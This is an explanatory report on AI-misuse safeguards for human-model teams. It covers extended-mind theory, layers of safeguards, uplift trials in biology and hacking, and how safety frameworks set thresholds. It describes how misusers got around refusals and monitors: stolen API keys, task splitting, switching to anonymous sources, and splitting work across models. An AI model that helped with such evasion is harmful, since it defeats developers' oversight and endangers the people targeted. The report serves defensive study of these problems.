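# Safeguards for AI models when a person and a model act together

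## What a human-AI hybrid actor is, and which safeguards it meets

A human-AI hybrid actor is one or more people and one or more AI models that work together so closely on a task that neither the people nor the models alone account for the result. For example, a shopkeeper who cannot program forms a hybrid actor with the model that wrote and maintains the software for their online store, because the store needs the model to keep running and the shopkeeper to supply the goods. Most hybrid actors are ordinary ones like this. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a synonym hardly qualifies, since the book would exist without the chatbot.

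Some human-AI hybrid actors do harm. Safeguards are the measures AI developers use to prevent, detect or stop harmful use of their systems. Most safeguards check a single answer, conversation or customer account, but harmful projects often extend beyond any one of these. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces a set of case studies, reports that people who abuse the company's models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Some also use different models at different points in one workflow, so no single log records the whole project.

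### Three degrees of coupling

Hybrid actors differ in who chooses the next step. In the loosest arrangement, the person asks the model for advice, reads the answer and does the work. In the middle arrangement, the model carries out steps that the person chooses. This requires an agent, which is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions as well as write text. In the tightest arrangement, the person writes the instructions and starts a process, the model runs it, and the person looks at the output later.

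Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of abuse that the maker of the Claude models found among its own users, describes the same range in computer intrusions between December 2025 and August 2026. Some intruders used Claude conversationally, as an engineering assistant. Others had it run commands on victims' networks while a human made each targeting decision. In the most automated cases, groups of agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days, although people still made a few decisions. According to Anthropic, a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. Autonomy makes an operation faster and cheaper, but it is not the only thing that determines how much damage the operation does.

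*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts human-AI pairs into three classes, using three axes: the cognitive complexity of the AI, the degree of human feedback control, and the richness and persistence of the exchange between the two. In an instrumental hybrid, a person controls a simple device, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. A co-operative hybrid joins two capable parties whose goals overlap, such as a person and a language model used as a collaborator. In an integrated hybrid, perception and decision-making are spread across both parts, and the human may or may not still be able to correct the whole.

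These classes do not match the three degrees. Someone who starts an agent on Friday and returns on Monday exchanges very little with it, so the map by Solé and colleagues places this pair further from integration than a person who talks to a chatbot all day, even though the agent does far more of the work. For safeguards, which steps the person delegates matters more than how much the two interact, because it affects how much of the plan reaches the developer. A person who only wants advice can keep the plan private, but one who delegates a whole process has to write much of it down. For example, one espionage group in Anthropic's account kept its target lists and standing instructions in files that its agents reloaded at each session. Delegating more can therefore leave a fuller record on the developer's side, though that record may not be candid.

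### When a person and a model count as one agent

Philosophers were asking where a thinker ends long before language models existed. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) began with the computer game Tetris, in which a player must judge whether a falling shape fits a slot. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 100, plus about 200 to select the button, and players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers argued that the rotation on the screen should count as thinking, because nobody would hesitate to call it that if it happened inside the head. Later writers named the rule behind this argument the parity principle.

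Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook. He decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there as well. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, on this view, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Four features make the case clear:

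- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

"The Extended Mind" calls the fourth feature arguable. It also allows that another person could take the notebook's place if trust, reliance and accessibility are high.

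A language model fits this description unevenly. It is easy to reach, and some people consult it about nearly everything. Some users endorse its output automatically, pasting it in unread as Otto relies on his notebook, while others check every paragraph as they would a colleague's memo. The user usually hasn't endorsed the output in the past, because the model produces sentences the user has never seen. By this standard, a person and a model come closer to being one mind as the person stops checking the output.

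The main objection to the extended mind comes from *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, where Adams and Aizawa argue that being coupled to a thinker does not make a thing part of the thinker. They call the contrary inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle, for example, are coupled to it without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa also argue that the extended mind lacks a "mark of the cognitive", a criterion that separates thinking from other processes. They propose non-derived content as that criterion: a thought has its meaning without the conventions that give ink on a page its meaning. They add that brains handle language and recognise faces, while DVD players and mobile phones do not. That evidence is dated, since current models do both. Their central argument still stands, because a model's fluency does not settle whether its internal states belong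 to its user's mind. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against both criticisms and notes that Adams and Aizawa accept extended cognition as a logical possibility.

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, they describe a single larger person rather than two parties. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a later statement by Clark that the human organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system. The word "currently" matters because an agent that works while its owner sleeps is not obviously less active than the owner.

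Theories of group agency allow for a new party. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) builds on *Group Agency*, List's 2011 book with Philip Pettit. List defines an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. Firms, courts and nation states can meet these conditions. He argues for taking this literally because social scientists cannot make sense of what certain organised collectives do without ascribing agency to them, and if a property is indispensable for explaining an entity's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that the entity really has it. List does not extend this to all cooperation. Workers who strike together act jointly, but the agents are still the individual workers.

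Critics object that a group mind is an unnecessary assumption if the members' thoughts and actions already explain what the group does. List and Pettit answer that the members' opinions alone do not determine the group's view, because it also depends on how the group reaches decisions. Suppose a committee of three will hire a candidate only if she is qualified and there is money to pay her. The first member believes both things, the second believes only that she is qualified, and the third believes only that there is money. If the committee votes on each condition, both pass by two to one and it hires her. If it votes directly on hiring, it turns her down by two to one, even though the members' opinions are the same. A critic can still reply that individuals adopted the voting procedure and follow it, so their opinions and the procedure together explain the outcome without a group mind.

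For one person working with one model, the parsimony objection usually holds, because the person's goals explain which steps follow while the model advises or carries out chosen steps. The case for a joint agent is stronger where several people and several long-running agents share work under standing rules and no participant sees the whole plan. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that in many such groups the humans would not form an agent by themselves. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, have no goals as a group, and filling all the right-handed employees' jobs with AI would not obviously give them any. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) had earlier asked whether people and artefacts could form "hybrid collective agents". Both works mainly concern responsibility, which is separate from whether a safeguard works.

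The idea of a hybrid actor requires only a removal test, in which one component is taken away to see whether performance drops. Clark and Chalmers also apply this test to their coupled systems. A pair can pass it whether or not the pair has a mind of its own, so the idea requires neither theory.

The human and the model respond to different pressures. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) observes that an AI agent may have no stake in the outcome and face no accountability, while the human often remains answerable for it. It also cites research in which acting through an AI made people less honest. A developer can threaten a customer with the loss of their account, but that threat doesn't work on a model, which the developer can retrain instead.

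### The safeguards in the order a user meets them

Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, but the first safeguard a user encounters is the usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with the model. A policy involves no monitoring, so it depends on users knowing their own purposes and following the rules, because they agree with them or because they fear losing access.

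Account checks may cover an email address, a phone number, a payment card, a network location and sometimes an identity document. These details describe the account holder, so the checks are useful only if the account holder is also the person giving the instructions. Criminals get around these checks by stealing API keys, the strings of characters that let software use a paid account. The activity then appears in the developer's records under the rightful owner's account. Anthropic describes one politically motivated intruder who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Resellers of model access can also stand between the developer and the person using the model.

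Refusal training, which makes a model decline requests it judges harmful, applies once the user types a request. The model has the text of the conversation and any files or tool results in it, so refusal depends on the harm being evident there or on the user describing the purpose truthfully. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator produced Russian state-aligned propaganda in the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real individuals as militants in a text meant to draw security action against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. The refusal protected those people from being named, but the propaganda work continued.

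A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs and can block those it labels dangerous. It typically checks one message or answer at a time. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to rely on the user's claims, provided that dangerous material can be recognised no matter who asks for it. This assumption is weakest for dual-use material, meaning knowledge or tools that can be used for both good and harm.

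A monitor flags suspected misuse in a conversation or an agent's actions, and it can do so after the event, when more information is available. Stateful monitoring accumulates evidence over many messages, sessions or accounts. It can still detect a project only if enough of the work passes through one developer's systems and something links the pieces. Anthropic says it can often detect an influence operation during planning but cannot see the operation once it goes live. In the Central African case, the first lead came from an outside research group, and the operator had done most of the planning offline.

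The last safeguard is the ban, which acts on what a monitor, an investigator or an outsider has already found. A ban works to the extent that losing the account hinders the user, and it works poorly on anyone who can open another account or move to another model. Anthropic says that, partly for this reason, it also builds new detections from the behaviour of banned users and shares information with authorities and other companies.

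### A mailing campaign with two models

An invented, harmless example helps show how much of a project each safeguard can cover. A retired librarian wants to stop a town council from closing a branch library, and plans to email 2,000 households. She uses a chat assistant from one developer and an agent from another. The assistant suggests how to structure the appeal and drafts separate versions for parents and pensioners. The agent removes duplicates from her address list and sorts the households into two groups. Finally, she has the agent send a batch of emails every Monday and file the replies. Within a few weeks, she has moved through all three degrees of coupling.

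| Safeguard | What it has to go on | What only the librarian knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Her acceptance of the terms, once with each developer | Whether the campaign keeps to them |
| Account checks | Two accounts, each with a valid name and payment card | That both accounts serve one project |
| Refusal training | A request for persuasive letters; a list to sort and a sending schedule | Whether the figures in the letter are true, and how she got the addresses |
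| Classifiers | Ordinary prose and a table of contact details | Who stands behind the letter |
| Monitors | Drafting sessions at one company, weekly batches at the other | What the other company's logs contain, and what she arranged by telephone |
| Bans | Nothing, unless someone flags an account | Whether she would carry on by other means |

Suppose that the organiser secretly works for a property firm that wants a different branch closed, has made up the figures and has bought the addresses from a data broker. The middle column could stay the same. Anthropic defines influence operations by their intent to deceive or covertly influence, and adds that they typically conceal their origin, sponsorship or coordination. A letter may show none of this. Operators sometimes reveal their intent, and one in Anthropic's account told the model to drop its warnings that claims were unverified. An organiser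 who handles the dishonest part without the model gives it no such instruction. A developer cannot flag every campaign like this without also flagging the librarian, which would add to the monitor's false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

### Limiting the model and limiting the pair

A safeguard may work on the model's behaviour without limiting what the person and model achieve together, so each safeguard needs a separate measure for each effect. Let *V*(*p*, *m*) be the most that person *p* can achieve on a given project with model *m*, within a fixed amount of time and money, and let *m*\* be the same model with the safeguard switched on. The safeguard's effect on the model's behaviour is how often *m*\* withholds help that *m* would have given, and its effect on the pair is *V*(*p*, *m*) − *V*(*p*, *m*\*).

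The first can be large while the second is close to zero, because the person can respond to the safeguard. If the assistant declined to draft her appeal, the librarian could write it herself, leave it out or ask another model. Let *a* be the best alternative open to her, which might be a rival model, a search engine or an evening with a typewriter. Since she can always fall back on *a*, *V*(*p*, *m*\*) is at least *V*(*p*, *a*). It follows that

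*V*(*p*, *m*) − *V*(*p*, *m*\*) ≤ *V*(*p*, *m*) − *V*(*p*, *a*).

The right-hand side is the model's uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available. A safeguard that only withholds help can therefore reduce what the person achieves by at most that uplift. For example, if the librarian could have written the letter without the model in an evening, a refusal adds at most an evening of work.

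Monitors and bans can do more than take away the model's help. If a developer passes its evidence to the police or warns the intended victims, the person may end up worse off than if they had never used the model.

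## Measuring what a person and a model can do together

A refusal can take away at most a model's uplift, so a developer needs to estimate that uplift before deciding how strongly to guard the model. Developers can estimate it directly by having some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, then comparing the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers also test models without a human participant, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

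### Uplift and synergy

Let *S*(*p*) be the share of attempts at a task that succeed when people work without the model, *S*(*m*) the share when the model works alone, and *S*(*p*, *m*) the share when they work together. Then

uplift = *S*(*p*, *m*) − *S*(*p*)

synergy = *S*(*p*, *m*) − max{*S*(*p*), *S*(*m*)}.

Uplift compares the pair with the person alone, while synergy compares it with whichever of the two does better alone. Suppose a person alone succeeds 10% of the time, a model alone 30%, and the pair 45%. The uplift is 35 percentage points and the synergy is 15. The person could have gained the other 20 points by handing the whole task to the model.

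Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 40% on this task. The model scores 30% when tested alone, so the developer doesn't have to add them, even though people who use the model succeed 45% of the time.

Synergy can also be negative. If the pair succeeded only 25% of the time, the uplift would still be 15 points, but the synergy would be −5, and the person would have done better to let the model work alone. A model-only test would then overstate what typical users achieve.

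Large synergy is easiest to get when a job's steps need different abilities. Imagine a job with two steps, such as repairing an old machine and writing software to run it. The person succeeds at the repair 90% of the time and at the software 10% of the time, while the model succeeds at the repair 10% of the time and at the software 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, either one alone finishes the job 9% of the time, but together they finish it 81% of the time if the person does the repair and the model writes the software.

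Uplift trials report averages over their participants, whereas *V* in the previous section was the most a person could achieve. A trial with ordinary participants can therefore understate what a skilled and determined person would do with the same model. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate whether a system can do a harmful task even once from how well it does the task compared with other methods. Uplift trials address the second question but don't settle the first.

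### Biology trials

Early trials, which tested models that are now long out of date, found little uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4 over internet access alone. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without a language model.

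*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most ambitious laboratory trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative.

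The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, but this estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so model access could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

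The results for partial progress were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that model access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. These results most naturally suggest a modest benefit, and an increase of more than about 2.6 times looks unlikely.

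In the chat logs, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the cloning task, errors that novices would struggle to notice. This may help explain why the benefit wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

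Work at a computer gave a very different result with models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Model access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of success rates is nearer 3.5.

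The researchers randomly assigned only the 47 participants who did the programming tasks, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models. Even so, the confidence interval lies well above 1, and model access helped on seven of the eight sets. Uplift depends on what else the person has available. On the eighth set, the researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, and the models gave no measurable benefit.

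### Computer security trials

RAND ran a comparable trial of hacking for the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three chains of linked attack tasks, and a randomly chosen half had access to AI models. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but the trial's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

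Safeguards affected this result. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so the hacking figures may understate how much the same models could help someone who got past the refusals. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, used models with their safety classifiers turned off. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

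Other evidence suggests the opposite, that AI helps skilled people more than beginners. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained much from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* adds that people oversaw the agents throughout. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Both patterns may also be real. A chatbot may help a beginner get started, while directing an agent through a hard problem takes knowledge that beginners lack.

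### Whether pairs beat their better member

Uplift can be large without any synergy. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had access to them. On one test of molecular biology, the model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%.

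This is consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that novices may rely too little on models that outperform them. In their own data, people who deferred more to the models scored higher.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether better ways of combining answers would help. Both concern people who check AI systems, rather than people who misuse them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had people and GPT-5-mini answer the same questions, then chose between their answers based on how confident each was. The combination was right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%, a gain of 0.4 points. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence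 was little help in identifying those questions.

Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

The other study had more room for synergy. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's planned action was unsafe. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of questions, the group was right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have scored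 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7).

Shi and colleagues could not find a rule that came close. They tried 260 configurations of datasets, confidence signals and human-model pairings, and even the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the person or the model alone, whichever was better. Showing people the model's suggestions also made their mistakes more like the model's. On questions that the model got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when people saw three candidate answers from a model.

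These results show how hard it is to choose between two finished answers. They are weaker evidence about long projects, because the person and the model can divide the steps of a project instead of both answering the same question. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied work that could be divided this way. They followed 41 people who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour university hacking contest, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges.

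The best agent would have placed second overall, at a cost of $96.32 and in about a fifth of the running time. Poor prompts and missing context limited many of the human teams more than the model's reasoning did. Beginners often repeated the same question, hoping for a better answer. Some challenges that required a lot of interaction with the target were hard for the agents but manageable for people. Most pairs did not take advantage of this difference, but a skilled person who knew where agents get stuck could.

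### How safety frameworks count human help

Developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Amazon-led paper *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) draws three common requirements from the frameworks' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The users must be non-experts, the model's help must let them reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and the model must give expert-level instruction that leads to material uplift. On this reading, the thresholds concern what the person and model can do together.

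Whether a model crosses one of Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds can depend on what kind of help counts. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and a model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also defined CB-2 by significant help, but to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It conceded that, on a very literal reading of this definition, many models already gave such help by making these teams more productive in general.

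By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed the test. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently holds such work back. Anthropic used to compare a team that has the model with the same team without it, but the comparison is now with the same team after it has recruited one of a few world-leading specialists. A model can be very helpful and still not meet this standard. In June, Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, yet did not cross CB-2.

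Every such threshold also needs a baseline, and developers choose different ones. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains uplift as giving an attacker capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else", which seems to include rival models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether its new model, Beam, helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In the trial, 20 people planned a hypothetical biological project. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but the trial was small and had one extreme result, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

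A baseline that moves with each new model can hide a large total uplift. If ten models in a row each raise novices' scores by 3 points over the previous model, each developer can truthfully report an uplift of 3 points, while a fixed baseline of the tools available before the first model would show 30. The moving baseline is still the right one for measuring what a single release or refusal changes, but the fixed baseline is better for judging how dangerous the world has become.

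Gupta and colleagues show how much a measure of a person and a model together can differ from a measure of the model's output alone. They asked 527 people with limited relevant education to write hypothetical attack plans. One group had only internet search, another had a pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

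| Type of weapon | Share of model instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The study's threshold for expert-level instruction was 10%, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have flagged all four domains, while the comparison between groups of people flagged one. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content moderation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' estimates of feasibility.

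Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed a similar split. Working alone, the model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to write a laboratory protocol, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. The assisted group averaged 4.3 of these errors, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. Although this did not meet Anthropic's threshold of fewer than 1.8, the company still applied its CB-1 safeguards.

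Such decisions are often based on little human evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objects that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. It adds that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. When a threshold depends on expert judgement of what a team could do, adding a few reviewers might change whether the model is found to cross it.

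### Whether testing the model alone could be enough

If models become good enough, the person might contribute almost nothing, and a test of the model alone would also measure what the pair can do. The best evidence for this comes from RAND's hacking trial. Human participants with 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent program, running two models from 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and otherwise stepped in only when a process hung.

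Progress since then has been fast. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The Mythos Preview protocol trial in biology offers some support too. Five runs by the model alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, while the biologists who used it averaged 4.3, although both groups were small.

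A person can be necessary to a project without making much difference to how well it goes. In RAND's rerun, someone had to install the agent and point it at a target, but almost anyone could have done so. A model-only test is a good substitute for a trial when people contribute only steps like these, but a poor one when the result depends on who is using the model.

Laboratory work still depends on the person, because a chatbot cannot handle cells. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the knowledge of models from 2025 was of little help to people without practical skill. Automation is reducing this dependence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes BioMARS, a system in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine biology with programming, reports that an OpenAI model wrote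 and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. Such equipment reduces the manual skill a person needs, but the person has to get access to it first.

The user's expertise also still matters. In its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, such as guessed figures and calculations that were off by a factor of ten, while others left them in their work. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, all the teams used the model. Two teams with plant specialists narrowly outscored three teams of general biologists because the specialists noticed problems the model had missed. But graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

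Finally, a model-only test can underestimate what the model itself can do. AISI, the UK institute, limits each attempt in its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and acknowledges that this limit understates the models' abilities. A persistent user can use more tokens, retry failures and combine several models.

The objection is therefore half right. A person can always choose to let the model run, so if a model can complete a dangerous task on its own, a person with that model can complete it too. A model that exceeds the danger threshold alone therefore needs safeguards even if no one runs a trial with users, provided that the test covered the real task and not just questions about it. But a model that stays below the threshold alone may still exceed it when used by someone who can correct its mistakes or do the steps it cannot. To find out, a developer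 has to include skilled users in its trials, because trials with novices mostly measure what the model can do for novices.

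## Refusal training and classifiers when the user withholds the purpose

Once tests show that a model could help someone do serious harm, the developer has to decide which requests the model should answer. Refusal training and classifiers apply that decision during a conversation, but there can be little information to base it on when a user does not say why they want help.

### How a model comes to refuse

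A language model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Refusal training changes those probabilities. The developer collects requests, has people or other models grade responses to them against its policy, and adjusts the model so that well-graded responses become more likely. The trained model tends to refuse new requests that resemble those it learned to refuse, rather than checking them against a list of banned requests.

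OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, that developers had traditionally trained models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright. This worked well against openly malicious prompts but was unreliable when users hid their intent. It also worked poorly for dual-use subjects, where a general answer may be safe even if a detailed one is not. OpenAI moved to "safe completions", which are graded on what the response contains. For example, someone who asks why two cleaning products are dangerous together can learn the reason without getting a recipe.

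A safe completion limits what anyone can get from one answer, whatever their purpose. It helps less when the harm comes from what the person does with a harmless answer.

### How a classifier decides

A classifier scores a piece of text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one that guards against hacking. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards. A probe screens all of Fable's traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. The probe passes anything related to computer security to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the text is blocked.

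To train this classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around refusals) that worry it most. It then added attacks generated by automated testers, with an emphasis on long tasks by agents.

Anthropic trains the biology classifier on examples it creates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic says it also sets a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable usually passes it to a less capable Claude model instead of simply refusing. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

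If nothing in the transcript distinguishes a thief from an honest user, a probe can't tell them apart any better than a reader can, even though it looks inside the model. The model computes its activations from the same text that the reader sees.

Developers can also use information from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model was trained to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who send Astra the same words can therefore get different answers. However, the flag has to come from a source other than the current conversation, such as earlier conversations or checks on the account.

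### Two users with the same request

Suppose two people each ask a model for a web page where visitors sign in with a name and password. One runs a chess club, and the other plans to steal passwords from people who mistake the page for a real company's site. If they type the same sentence, the model is equally likely to refuse each of them. Better training cannot change this, because nothing in the sentence distinguishes the two. Asking what the page is for helps only if the thief answers honestly or lies badly, because the model usually can't check the answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

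In practice, some people do give themselves away. Let *d* be the share of harmful requests that no harmless user would write, and suppose that the rest look exactly like harmless ones. If a rule blocks a share *F* of harmless requests, it also blocks a share *F* of the harmful requests that look like them. The share of harmful requests it blocks, *H*, therefore has an upper limit:

*H* ≤ *d* + (1 − *d*)*F*.

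If 30% of harmful requests are recognizable as harmful from their text and the developer is willing to block 1% of harmless requests, the rule can stop at most 30.7% of harmful ones. To stop 60%, it would have to block about 43% of harmless requests. A better classifier can get closer to the limit but can't exceed it, because the limit depends on how many harmful requests are recognizable, and that share falls as harmful users learn to say less.

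A developer has to decide whether to block requests that both harmful and harmless users send. Let *q* be the share of people sending a particular request who mean harm, *C* the harm prevented by blocking one of them, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking one harmless user. Blocking is worthwhile if *qC* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*. If one sender in 10,000 means harm, *C* must be more than 9,999 times *B*. That is implausible for a sign-in page, which a thief could copy from elsewhere, but plausible for expert help with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

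### Refusals in Anthropic's misuse cases

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse describes an Iranian operator, labelled GTG-30006, who used free accounts to develop spyware and fake sign-in pages aimed at people inside Iran. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. In later sessions, the operator hid the purpose through task splitting, which means breaking a project into smaller requests that each look harmless. Each request looked like ordinary web development, and the safeguards performed less consistently. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these smaller requests, so the size of the drop is unknown.

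Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from GTG-34007, a pair of units linked to Iran's security agencies, but the safeguards let through many of the units' requests for surveillance software. One unit had Claude build a web interface for a system of case files on Iranians, and the code for such an interface looks much like the code for any other office database.

GTG-27006's requests revealed even less about their purpose. This actor, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to find suppliers and draft tender documents and requests for quotes. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic believes the likely customers were the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. A model that refused requests like these would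 be of little use for ordinary purchasing work.

But the actor also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. The purpose therefore appeared in the account, though not in most of the requests that served it. A system that connected the briefings to the supplier searches would have had much more information for judging those searches, which is the reason for accumulating evidence across sessions.

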